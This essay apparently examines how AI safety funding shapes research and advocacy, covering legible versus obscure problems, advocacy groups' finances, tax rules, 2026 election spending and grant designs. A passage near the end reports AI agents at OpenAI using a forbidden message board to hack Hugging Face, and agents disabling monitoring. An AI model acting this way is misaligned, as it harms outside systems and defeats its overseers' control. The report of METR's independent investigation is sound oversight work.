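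No comparable figures exist for replications and null results, confidential advice or long projects. McAleese's list includes 223 people at organisations he labels as governance, but it doesn't separate private advice from published reports. Arb excludes policy work and, according to its *Methodology* page, uses only public information and doesn't compile funding figures. The closest figure to a funding share for hard-to-show research is the insider's estimate of $40 million a year for "more ambitious" work, which depends heavily on how that term is defined.

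However, Arb lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, the British research agency ARIA and the UK's AI Security Institute as funders of Kosoy's agenda. The agenda is obscure and has only three staff, but it is clearly possible to fund. It may be small because few people can do the work, or because few want to.

### Wei Dai's case against solving the obvious problems

In November 2025 Wei Dai, who has spent years trying to draw attention to neglected problems in AI safety, argued that the preference for legible work is worse than a waste of effort. His argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* goes like this:

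1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a safety problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. Solving that problem removes a reason to wait, so the release comes sooner.
3. Leaders won't wait for problems they don't understand, and an earlier release leaves researchers less time to solve them.
4. Work on well-understood problems therefore does little good and may do harm, while work on obscure ones is much more valuable if progress on both is equally feasible.
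5. Problems that are obscure to leaders are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, so too few people work on them.

Suppose researchers need six years to solve a problem that a company's leaders understand, and eight years to solve an obscure one. The leaders will release a powerful model as soon as the first problem is solved, so the model will be in use for two dangerous years before the obscure problem is solved. If donors fund extra work that solves the understood problem in four years, the dangerous period grows to four years. If someone convinces the leaders that the obscure problem is real, they wait all eight years and the dangerous period disappears.

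Dai's list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes decision theory, metaethics (what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) and metaphilosophy (what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well). An executive could easily approve a new model without having thought about any of them.

Many people who replied to Dai disputed that leaders will wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought competition would push companies to release a system even if they were clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Someone else replied that today's models aren't very dangerous, so releasing them with known faults is little evidence of what leaders would do with a model that could kill people.

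Dai answered that his argument still applies to problems that would delay a release. For most AI companies, he thought, these included a model that helps people build biological weapons or says it wants to cause human extinction. With that limit the argument holds, but it covers much less research. A commenter gave the example of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was joining Anthropic. Carlsmith's help would probably improve the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, but the commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would have delayed a model because the document was worse.

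Doubts about whether leaders will wait also weaken Dai's own proposal to make obscure problems easier to understand. If leaders release systems despite problems they understand, explaining another problem to them may not stop them, and somebody would still have to solve it.

Another reply is that legibility depends on the audience. Many AI safety researchers think they already understand enough to say nobody should build superhuman AI yet, but most voters and officials don't, so one commenter saw MIRI's public campaign as an example of what Dai recommends. Dai partly agreed, but thought MIRI focused too much on the risk that AI systems with the wrong goals take over, because after a breakthrough on that problem, the public would see no reason to keep waiting, even though other dangers remained.

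Dai's claim about funders is also weaker because a minister and a specialist grantmaker may find quite different problems obscure. The grantmaker can spend a week with a mathematician, and four funders evidently saw merit in Kosoy's agenda. Funders are more likely to share leaders' blind spots if they have little technical knowledge or rely on what is already in the news.

Researchers may also be unable to reach some obscure problems without first solving more visible ones. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Researchers who want to align systems more capable than their overseers may first need experience aligning current models, for instance by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Dai would question how much the harder problem depends on the easier one, and ask whether even more obscure problems deserve attention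 first. There is also a practical case for waiting, since a problem often becomes easier to solve at about the time it becomes visible, because researchers can then reproduce it in a real model and test remedies on it.

Dai's proposal complicates the worry about donors, because it favours some visible work. He thinks making an obscure problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it, and better than working on it directly while leaders can't see why they should adopt a solution. An essay, a briefing or a demonstration could do this. He would presumably see less value in another demonstration of a danger that officials already recognise. He also argues that once a problem is widely understood, people should switch to others that are still obscure, rather than carry on out of institutional momentum. That might be especially hard for a nonprofit whose donors know it for its work on a single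 danger.

### Is the field looking under the streetlight?

John Wentworth made a broader criticism in December 2024. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. His story of Alice and Bob explains how funding could keep researchers on easier problems, but he assumes that most of the field works this way and refers sceptics to other essays. The essay therefore offers little to persuade readers who think the easier problems might well be the right ones to work on.

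The best support for the part about funding comes from replies to him. A young researcher wrote that almost all junior researchers have reason to keep producing papers for longer than they should. This researcher had stopped over the previous six months, and would have stopped sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress. Someone involved in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wanted participants to have a year or two to explore without six-month grants "looming over them". Another person recalled that, about five years earlier, colleagues had said openly that the real problems were too hard and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related.

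These comments are first-hand or second-hand reports of adaptation, which the selection arithmetic cannot provide. But there are only a handful of them, all from people who chose to respond to an essay about bad incentives. Wentworth also blamed recruitment through university student clubs, but a commenter with MATS data replied that only about 20% of recent participants were undergraduates and about half were working professionals.

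The same pattern could arise because researchers choose tractable problems, and work that looks easy may still lead to real progress. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared Wentworth's complaint to the way some language researchers had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress towards real understanding, though the networks turned out to be a very large advance. But Gao also pointed out that several papers now considered crucial attracted little attention when they appeared, so his history doesn't show that popularity is a good guide.

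Their exchange narrowed the disagreement considerably. Wentworth agreed that interpretability could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. He still considered 90% of interpretability research worthless, but didn't think the incentives there were too bad. In McAleese's count, interpretability is the largest specific subject and employs about a fifth of technical staff, so Wentworth's complaint about incentives applies to a good deal less of the field than he suggests in his essay.

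Theoretical research may also have shrunk because it stalled. One critic suggested that many leading alignment researchers of 2018 had seen little progress on their agendas since, and guessed that sticking with failing approaches had done as much damage as choosing problems because they were easy to study. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, and without experiments to test their ideas, they can spend years on elegant mathematics that turns out to be useless. Many people then concluded from MIRI's declaration of defeat that any similar approach was doomed. A researcher MIRI had once supported thought this was the wrong lesson, because MIRI had also been poorly organised and had paid too little attention to earlier research.

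The stall explains the fall in MIRI's theory staff better than donor pressure does. Pressure from short grants more convincingly explains what newcomers choose to work on, because a young researcher with six months of funding can't easily find out whether three years of work on a hard problem would produce results. Both explanations could be true, in which case theory would be left with few experienced researchers and few newcomers to replace them.

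A clearer case of displacement would be a theorist who was making good progress and stopped for lack of funding. One researcher who replied to Wentworth came fairly close. They had repeatedly worked on the hard problems alone and unfunded for months, and burned out each time. They felt let down by funders but didn't describe any results that more money would have let them finish.

### Would better explanations be enough?

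If funders overlook research because it is hard to understand, researchers might solve the problem with small changes to their presentation, such as a clearer summary or a list of milestones, without changing the research itself. One objection is that this won't help the most important projects, because they attempt a leap beyond what anyone currently understands. Even the researcher may not yet have the right words for the question, so a little rewriting won't show a funder the project's value. Rewarding proposals that are easy to tidy up could draw people towards less ambitious research.

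Funders who can't judge a project can still back the person. A researcher first does work that others can evaluate, then uses the resulting reputation to raise money for something nobody else understands yet. The young researcher who regretted producing too many papers still thought one good paper was well worth writing, because it shows funders that its author can do research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for Wentworth's own research is at least consistent with funders backing a person in this way.

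Reputation helps less for newcomers and for people who are good at slow conceptual work but not at work that quickly produces a first paper. It also takes time to build. As another reply to Wentworth pointed out, Einstein took about ten years to get from the first inkling of an idea to a theory, and a funder who met him in the third year would have had little evidence to judge him by.

Explaining the problem may be more realistic than explaining the project, because a funder can understand why a question matters without being able to judge a particular attempt to answer it. Dai reports that some of the problems he has written about have become more widely understood, perhaps partly because of his efforts, but others remain obscure to many of the people who would need to act on them.

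## When does publicity cost an organisation money?

Public advocacy, like obscure research, can be hard to fund. The Center for AI Policy pressed the US Congress for strong laws against catastrophic AI risk. It closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money to continue.

A former employee has described the center's work over about two years. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and ran eight briefings in Congress. They drafted a model law that would require licences and independent audits for advanced AI. They also held an event where safety researchers demonstrated AI risks to politicians. Politico, Wired, Fox and other outlets featured the center 46 times.

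The work's outcomes are less certain. According to the employee, congressional offices accepted the center's edits to three draft bills, and three offices quoted its endorsements in press releases. But the employee admits that nobody really knows how much the work achieved.

### Why the center ran out of money

Most of the donors who had eagerly given the center six-figure sums in 2024 turned it down in 2025. The employee blames the center's own mistakes, funders' high standard for advocacy, and a general preference for research.

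The center had hired too quickly. Some people ended up in jobs that didn't suit them, and the team lacked technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. Several people who knew the funders read a draft of the employee's account and replied that these problems mattered more than any dislike of advocacy. The employee then gave the mistakes more weight. Other advocacy groups started without obvious trouble raising money, which supports that view.

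The evidence for a preference for research is rougher. The center's director counted about three researchers for every advocate in AI governance, and the employee thinks the ratio is closer to five to one. The employee is 90% confident that direct lobbying gets between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding. The best guess of someone familiar with the field's funding was 2.5%, which the employee calculates is about $20 million a year. There may be few people whom funders would trust to lobby well, so a low share doesn't prove bias.

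The employee also argues that funders favour groups with immediate, concrete outputs. But the center could point to its meetings, briefings and news stories, so a lack of such outputs can't fully explain why donors left. They may have doubted that any of this work would lead to a law.

PauseAI has had even less money. This volunteer movement, with groups in more than fifteen countries, wants an international pause on the development of advanced AI. In mid-2026 it reported that it had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, excluding PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Coefficient's average AI grant in 2025 was about three times that amount. In February 2026, PauseAI helped organise a London march of about 300 people, which the BBC covered, and held a conference at the European Parliament. By mid-2026 it still had only enough money to last until October, and it needed $300,000 a year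 just to keep going.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had been friendlier to advocacy than most large funders. It supported the Center for AI Policy more than once and promised matching grants to MIRI and Palisade. But in 2026 it tried out eligibility rules meant to avoid funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the fund's recommenders. The post says the rules were confusing, wasted evaluators' time, left applicants unsure where they stood and could exclude good projects. It gives no reason for the rules, which might reflect legal caution, fear of political attacks or a belief that advocacy does less good.

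### What the law allows

US tax law makes lobbying harder to fund than research. A charity registered under section 501(c)(3) can offer donors a tax deduction, but it can do only a limited amount of lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit and take some part in politics, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations must follow extra rules to fund a 501(c)(4), and many company matching schemes can't fund one.

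The deduction matters most for large gifts. Under rules that took effect in 2026, a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity cannot deduct the first $25,000, which is 0.5% of income. Deducting the remaining $975,000 reduces the donor's federal tax by 35% of that amount, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give a lobbying group only $658,750, so the group would need to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be equally attractive. By contrast, someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction whether the gift goes to a charity or a lobbying group.

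But these limits apply to lobbying and elections, and a charity can seek publicity in many other ways, such as publishing a bestseller, organising a march or showing journalists a model that cheats at chess. One donor, who has written several guides to donating to AI safety, says that charities doing public advocacy are also short of money, with the possible exception of MIRI. If so, tax law is only a small part of the explanation.

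### Doubts about campaigning

Some funders think public campaigns can do harm. A failed research project usually just wastes money, but a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. Funders also worry that weak advocates use up officials' limited time. The center's director estimated that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. On that estimate, one poor meeting could use up all the time an aide has for AI that year. The former employee replies that a meeting can also make an official more interested, and that AI will become a political issue whether or not safety groups take part.

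Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), expressed a milder doubt in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He thinks people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone should argue this loudly, because a lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he credits most concrete progress, such as AI companies' safety policies and export controls on chips, to dozens of people who worked mostly out of sight for years.

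Quiet work may not be enough. In Brussels, a member of the European Parliament told PauseAI's organisers that she agreed with them but couldn't act without public support. A funder could accept that point and still doubt that PauseAI will build the support. PauseAI's staff acknowledge that a mass movement could drift, become polarised or turn against AI in general, and they have adopted a charter and a code of conduct to prevent this.

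A less flattering explanation is that many large funders own shares in AI companies, or are close to people who do, and so avoid funding groups that might slow those companies down. The person who suggested this wasn't confident that it had hurt the center, and gave Jaan Tallinn as a counterexample. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, but he has funded groups that want to slow AI down, including the center.

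### Lightcone and its former funders

Publicity can also make funders answerable for a group's politics or reputation. Lightcone Infrastructure says it has lost money this way. In 2025 it worked on the website for MIRI's book and built the one for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, which drew more than 9 million views. Yet in December it appealed for about $2 million and warned that it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its appeal, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155 raised.

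Lightcone wrote in its appeal that many of its past institutional funders had stopped giving or cut back because of "political or institutional constraints", although they still considered its work cost-effective. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, argues that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation at some point between mid-2023 and early 2024. After that, Habryka says, Open Philanthropy's staff could recommend a project only if it was obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, and they had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

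The podcast's hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to send a guest but provided a written response, which the hosts read out. A commenter who admitted knowing little of the background thought Moskovitz had moral objections to some views and conduct in the community around LessWrong, and was less concerned about reputation. An outsider can't easily separate these motives, since a donor may dislike being associated with something because he thinks it is wrong.

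Lightcone has some support for its claim that its funders still valued the work, since it quotes a Coefficient grantmaker who considers LessWrong strongly positive for AI safety. But that is one employee's opinion of one project, and Lightcone also runs an expensive conference venue. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects. Open Philanthropy had therefore begun to withdraw well before *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The scenario's fame can't have caused that first withdrawal, and it didn't bring in enough money to replace what Lightcone had lost.

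Muehlhauser has confirmed that Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He thought this made little practical difference, because other donors had millions of dollars for such work and his team couldn't find enough good projects to spend it on. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. He also thought people would be less willing to start such groups if they knew the field's main funder wouldn't support them.

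Habryka's reply describes early selection, in which some organisations are never founded. This would leave no closures to count, and the funder would see a shortage of applicants, just as it would if talented people were really scarce. The disagreement is also more about a group's political associations than its fame, since an obscure conservative think tank could face the same limit.

### The charge that donors manufacture alarm

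Donors also face attacks for funding AI safety at all. In November 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his argument, which relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that call for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin, and puts their total spending on extinction-level risk from AI at more than $1 billion. She concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

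Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including their politics, media and use of AI, so the gap isn't enough to establish what effect donors had.

Weiss-Blatt's total is also a poor measure of how much publicity donors bought, because it includes money for studying AI risk as well as for warning people about it. Someone familiar with AI safety funding guessed that advocacy, broadly defined, gets 5% to 15% of the money. If the whole field receives about $800 million a year, as the center's former employee estimated, advocacy would get $40 million to $120 million, which could pay for a good deal of persuasion. Sacks thinks these donors have paid for a global publicity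 campaign, while the center's former staff think the donors have given advocacy far too little. Both could be partly right if donors pay for reports and journalism but avoid lobbying.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, while the billionaires worry about extinction. He argued that if the billionaires' money had shaped public opinion, the public ought to share more of their fears. He also argued that a serious risk is no less serious because some rich people agree about it. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work and that AI has enormous potential to do good.

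Some of the accusers have wealthy backers too. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, criticises a *New York Post* article about a later report by the Bull Moose Project. The report claimed that a network centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and that donors had publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The article quoted the head of Build American AI without mentioning who funds the organisation. It is linked to Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A marketing agency working for Build American AI had offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video portraying Chinese AI as a threat.

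The accusers' funding doesn't make their figures wrong, but $5.9 billion is implausibly high as a total for AI safety. The thirteen funders in Manifund's table gave $566 million in 2025, and at that rate they would need more than ten years to give $5.9 billion. The figure probably includes much of Coefficient's giving to global health and other causes.

Such accusations can still make donors cautious. Someone who works in government relations thought earlier press coverage linking AI safety groups to their funders might have frightened some of the Center for AI Policy's donors, but didn't know whether it had. Small donations could help, because a group with thousands of supporters is harder to portray as one billionaire's project. A donor may also dislike political work without any pressure from critics, as Buterin did when he publicly objected to the Future of Life Institute's campaigning.

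### Money before the 2026 election

Donors became much more willing to pay for politics during 2026. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on US races by mid-October, more than twice the rough figure of $20 million for a whole year of direct lobbying. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million from donors including researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research.

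The donors were partly reacting to Leading the Future, which had launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose politicians who wanted to regulate AI. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving after he saw the group's early fundraising and campaigning. He feared that politicians would stay silent about AI if a rich and ruthless group might attack them. Other donors gave similar reasons, so the industry's campaign seems to have increased donations to its opponents.

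*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that, as of October, Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter and had spent $28.4 million. Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million gift after protests from OpenAI's staff. Meanwhile, Tomorrow Together, a new safety group, announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws.

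Hashim and Irwin think incidents involving rogue AI turned voters towards regulation and made Leading the Future's positions untenable. They aren't detached observers, because their newsletter reported on Brockman's donations and may have helped stir up the protests. The safety side outspent only one industry committee, and Meta alone planned to spend $65 million on state races.

Little of this money could have saved the groups that struggled earlier. A charity can't spend money on candidates, and a donor who wants to win an election has no particular reason to fund a think tank afterwards. Some of the largest sums also came from Anthropic, an AI company, which gave Public First $20 million. A group like METR would have to refuse that money. Electoral work also alienates possible allies. Some Democrats complained that Guardrails Alliance opposed members of their party and could help elect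 Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI.

### Who pays for which kind of attention

Donors do pay for publicity, but they differ in the kind they want and the risks they will accept:

| Payer | Public-facing work it has funded | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient and Good Ventures | Demonstrations, journalism, policy research | Little lobbying, and not some right-of-centre advocacy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | The Center for AI Policy, MIRI, Palisade | New rules against many advocacy projects |
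| Readers and supporters | Lightcone, PauseAI, MIRI's appeal | Modest sums, even after wide publicity |
| Technology workers and wealthy individuals | Election campaigns | Money tied to particular races |
| Anthropic | Public First | Some safety groups refuse company money |

Large funders back some organisations with controversial messages. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million after it published a book arguing that nobody should build superintelligence. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group that lobbies. An organisation's fame seems to deter funders less than the prospect of taking sides in party politics or being blamed for a campaign they can't control.

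A nonprofit that wants Coefficient's money therefore has reason to produce careful reports and private briefings, while one that depends on the public has reason to talk about what already worries people. PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", for example, starts with employment and leads on to extinction. PauseAI has adapted how it presents its cause, much as the Ogoni movement did when it began to emphasise pollution. It would be agenda drift if PauseAI gave up its work on extinction because jobs brought in more supporters, but its staff still say their goal is to prevent catastrophe.

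## Which funding arrangements weaken the pull?

In the multitask model, a reward of 1.5 for visible work doubled that work and cut hidden work from two units to one. A funder could reduce that reward or reward hidden work as well. Funders have tried several ways of doing this, mostly outside AI safety, and each has side effects.

### Longer grants that tolerate failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. Standard NIH grants usually last three to five years, pay for a project described in advance and are hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, chooses scientists instead of projects, usually appoints them for five years at first and lets them change direction. Scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other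 support.

The NIH's approach can discourage risky work. Azoulay and colleagues cite Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. Reviewers thought one of them, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. He put most of his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his grant if it didn't work in time. It worked, and he later shared a Nobel Prize, but other researchers might well have taken the reviewers' advice.

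The study covered 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but mostly relied on ordinary grants. Azoulay and colleagues dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose major papers and past funding resembled those of the Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's output changed.

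| Type of paper | Effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | +55% |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | +96% |
| Flops, cited less than anything the scientist had published before | +35% |

The figure for flops comes from a simpler comparison that does not track changes from before to after the appointments. Hughes scientists also changed topics more. These results are what you would expect if the scientists took bigger risks, and the flops make it less likely that Hughes simply picked scientists who were bound to succeed. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments, so a funder who judged the work after three years would have seen no benefit.

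Hughes didn't choose scientists at random, however, and its judges may have recognised people who were about to try something new. It also gave its scientists generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH scientists did. The study can't separate the effect of longer funding from the effects of freedom, better feedback and extra money. It also measured success by citations, which are a form of attention from other scientists, so it can't show whether long grants help research that hardly anyone cites.

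In the multitask model, a longer grant reduces the reward for visible work because staff face fewer renewals. Halving the reward from 1.5 to 0.75 would reduce visible work from four units to three and raise hidden work from one to 1.5. But Hughes looked for people who had already had a "big hit", and the number of major papers a scientist had published strongly predicted appointment. Long grants may therefore shift the pressure to newcomers trying to win one. Funders also pay for failed work for longer. Hughes ended only 15.5% of appointments at the first review, and a scientist's achievements had little effect on the decision then but a considerable effect at the second review.

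Coefficient's grant to Epoch AI lasts three years, which is less time than the Hughes scientists needed to pull ahead. AI research moves faster than biology, though, so three years might be enough for some projects.

### Large gifts with no conditions

Between 2020 and 2022, the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave hundreds of nonprofits large, unexpected gifts that they could spend as they wished. Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, studied 567 of these gifts. They averaged $8.4 million, and a typical gift about equaled the recipient's 2019 revenue. She matched each recipient to four nonprofits with similar spending, donations, grantmaking and staff numbers, and compared how both groups' finances changed.

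Within two years, recipients had raised additional donations worth 64% of the average gift, or about $5.4 million, and had increased their spending by slightly more than the gift. They gave away about a quarter of the new spending as grants and divided the rest among their activities much as before. Walsh takes the extra grants as a sign that the nonprofits were running out of equally good ways to expand their own work.

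Recipients didn't put a larger share of their money into management and savings, even those whose earlier funding was mostly restricted. We would expect them to have done so if restrictions had been forcing nonprofits to neglect both, as the starvation cycle predicts. They may have had to keep overhead low because they were still raising money from donors who dislike it.

Pay had also risen two years after the gift. The highest-paid employee earned 9% more than at similar nonprofits, the next four earned 13.6% more, and other staff earned 5.8% more. If the raises are permanent but the extra donations aren't, the five highest-paid employees will eventually receive 23 cents of every dollar of the gift and those donations. Walsh treats the raises as a sign that managers used some of the money for their own benefit, but better pay may also have helped nonprofits keep good staff.

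A nonprofit that receives a single large gift and expects never to need another has no reason to do visible work for the donor's sake. In the model, its hidden work would return to two units. Scott's recipients weren't in that position for long, because they spent the equivalent of the gift within two years. The Future of Life Institute received a far larger windfall and could ignore donors for much longer.

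The evidence suggests that a gift of about a year's revenue makes a nonprofit bigger without changing it much. But the tax forms Walsh used wouldn't show whether a research group had moved from demonstrations to theory. Matching on finances also can't rule out that Scott chose nonprofits that were already better run or about to become popular. Her choice may itself have attracted the extra donations, since other donors could take it as a sign of quality.

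### Paying for results after they arrive

Retrospective funding pays for work that has already succeeded. Researchers need money before then, so an investor can fund a project at the start in return for a share of any later reward. Manifund has tried a version of this. The arrangement could help very small projects, which cost large funders too much to investigate, because an investor may know the researcher personally.

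It also allows time for the value of hidden work to become clear. A theorem that seemed pointless in 2026 might prove essential by 2030. However, investors have to predict what future judges will recognise. Suppose a demonstration and a theory project each cost $100,000 and have a 10% chance of success. If judges always recognised success, an investor would break even with a prize of $1 million. If they recognised 80% of successful demonstrations but only 20% of successful theory, the break-even prize would be $1.25 million for the demonstration and $5 million for the theory project. With a prize of $2 million for either, investors would back only the demonstration.

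In the model, retrospective funding therefore rewards hidden work only if that work becomes visible later, or if the judges are experts who can recognise it anyway. Otherwise, a large prize makes the pull stronger. Investors may also back dangerous projects, because they share in the prize if the project succeeds but lose only their stake if it does serious harm. To award a prize for preventing a catastrophe, judges must also decide what prevented it.

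### Private reports and later checks

A funder who reads confidential reports can reward research that the public never sees. In the model, a reward of 1.5 for both visible and hidden work leads staff to do three units of each, rather than four visible and one hidden. This works only if the funder can judge hidden work about as accurately as visible work, which probably requires a specialist.

Open Philanthropy relied on something like private reporting when it supported MIRI's unpublished research. But this gives more power to the few funders who see the reports, and a group that loses their support has little to show anyone else.

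Checks by outsiders after a grant ends could make such reports more trustworthy, and they are badly needed in AI governance, where few donors find out what their grants achieved. Random checks could miss the most valuable grants, though. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, Alexander Berger describes much of Coefficient's work as "hits-based giving", in which perhaps 1% of grants produce nearly all the value. If only one of a hundred grants succeeds, a random check of ten has a 10% chance of including it. Berger's answer is to look for the hits and investigate those closely, without asking whether every project did what it promised.

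Accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few hits protects ambitious projects, but a funder that examines only apparent hits may overlook less visible successes and never find out that most of its other grants were wasteful. Reich accepts the case for long bets and thinks funders are wrong to demand measurable results within a year. He also thinks some giving based on the very distant future relies too little on evidence.

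Hughes offers a practical compromise. Its scientists published a median of 25 papers in their first five years but could submit only five for review, so they had little reason to publish more just to look productive. Eminent scientists from outside the institute did the reviewing. An AI safety funder could ask a group for its five best results, published or not, and pay outside experts to read them in confidence. However, the field is small, so many of those experts will be friends or rivals of the people they review.

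### Contracts, and work inside AI companies

Paid contracts let a nonprofit earn money without appealing to donors. A client who needs a benchmark or a risk assessment can judge the product directly and has no reason to care whether journalists like it. But in the model, contract work is another rewarded task, so it can displace hidden research just as demonstrations can. Clients also pay for answers to their own questions, which may not be the most important ones.

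METR's investigation at OpenAI shows that a nonprofit can depend on a company without taking its money. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI then let two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was working for METR on contract, investigate on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

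Redwood doesn't need to rely on small donors, but this is mainly because of Coefficient, which gave it $36 million in November 2025, as Smith reports.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version and could remove any other nonpublic information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, apart from removals the report notes.

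METR also admits to a subtler influence on some of its wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. It needs good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents.

Redwood Research works with AI companies and still questions their practices publicly. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies it advises. It also lists blog posts that question how Google DeepMind trains its models and how well OpenAI responds when agents disable monitoring. The same page links to several news stories about the Hugging Face attack, so some of Redwood's most visible work began inside a company, with no audience.

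### How much money is coming?

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could bring many more donors into the field. Berger told Smith in late summer that wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI might add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He assumed that both companies would list their shares and that donors would spend 10% of their charitable assets a year. The money would be spread across all causes and would increase total US giving by less than a tenth. Berger told Reich that the assets were perhaps $400 billion, but called both that figure and the spending rate highly uncertain.

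Sceptics mostly dispute the 10%. Reich says that even during past booms in philanthropy, rich people gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice, head of the charity GiveDirectly, who puts the usual rate for the very rich at 1.2% of assets. At that rate, $400 billion would produce $4.8 billion a year. Geneva Global also cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires, one of them Scott, who had consistently given away 10% or more of their fortunes a year.

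Reich also worries about donor-advised funds. These accounts give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Fortune (2026) reports that they hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it a year. That is well above 10%, so on average the accounts aren't obviously a bottleneck. But Reich points out that individual accounts can still sit untouched for decades. He also says the estimate could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have good reason to give quickly.

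If 5% of the new money went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year under Berger's estimate and $240 million at Allardice's rate. The larger amount is about three and a half times what the thirteen funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three routes by which shares could reach charities. At the closing price on 23 November, $87.64, they were worth roughly this much:

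| Route | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company hasn't announced when it will pay out |
| Staff pledges and company matches | $70 billion | Most staff face limits on selling for up to 180 days |
| The seven co-founders' pledges | $118 billion | Not legally binding, and limits on selling last up to a year |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches the shares that longer-serving employees pledge three to one, and those that newer employees pledge one to one. KQED reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. None of this money is reserved for AI safety, and much of it may go to other causes.

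### What would the new donors reward?

Plentiful money could weaken the pull even if donors' tastes didn't change. Groups might only have to be good enough to get funded, as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round. If funders could afford to renew 90% of visible projects and 90% of hidden ones, the mix of the two would stay the same. A group that could turn to other funders could also disagree with Coefficient more easily.

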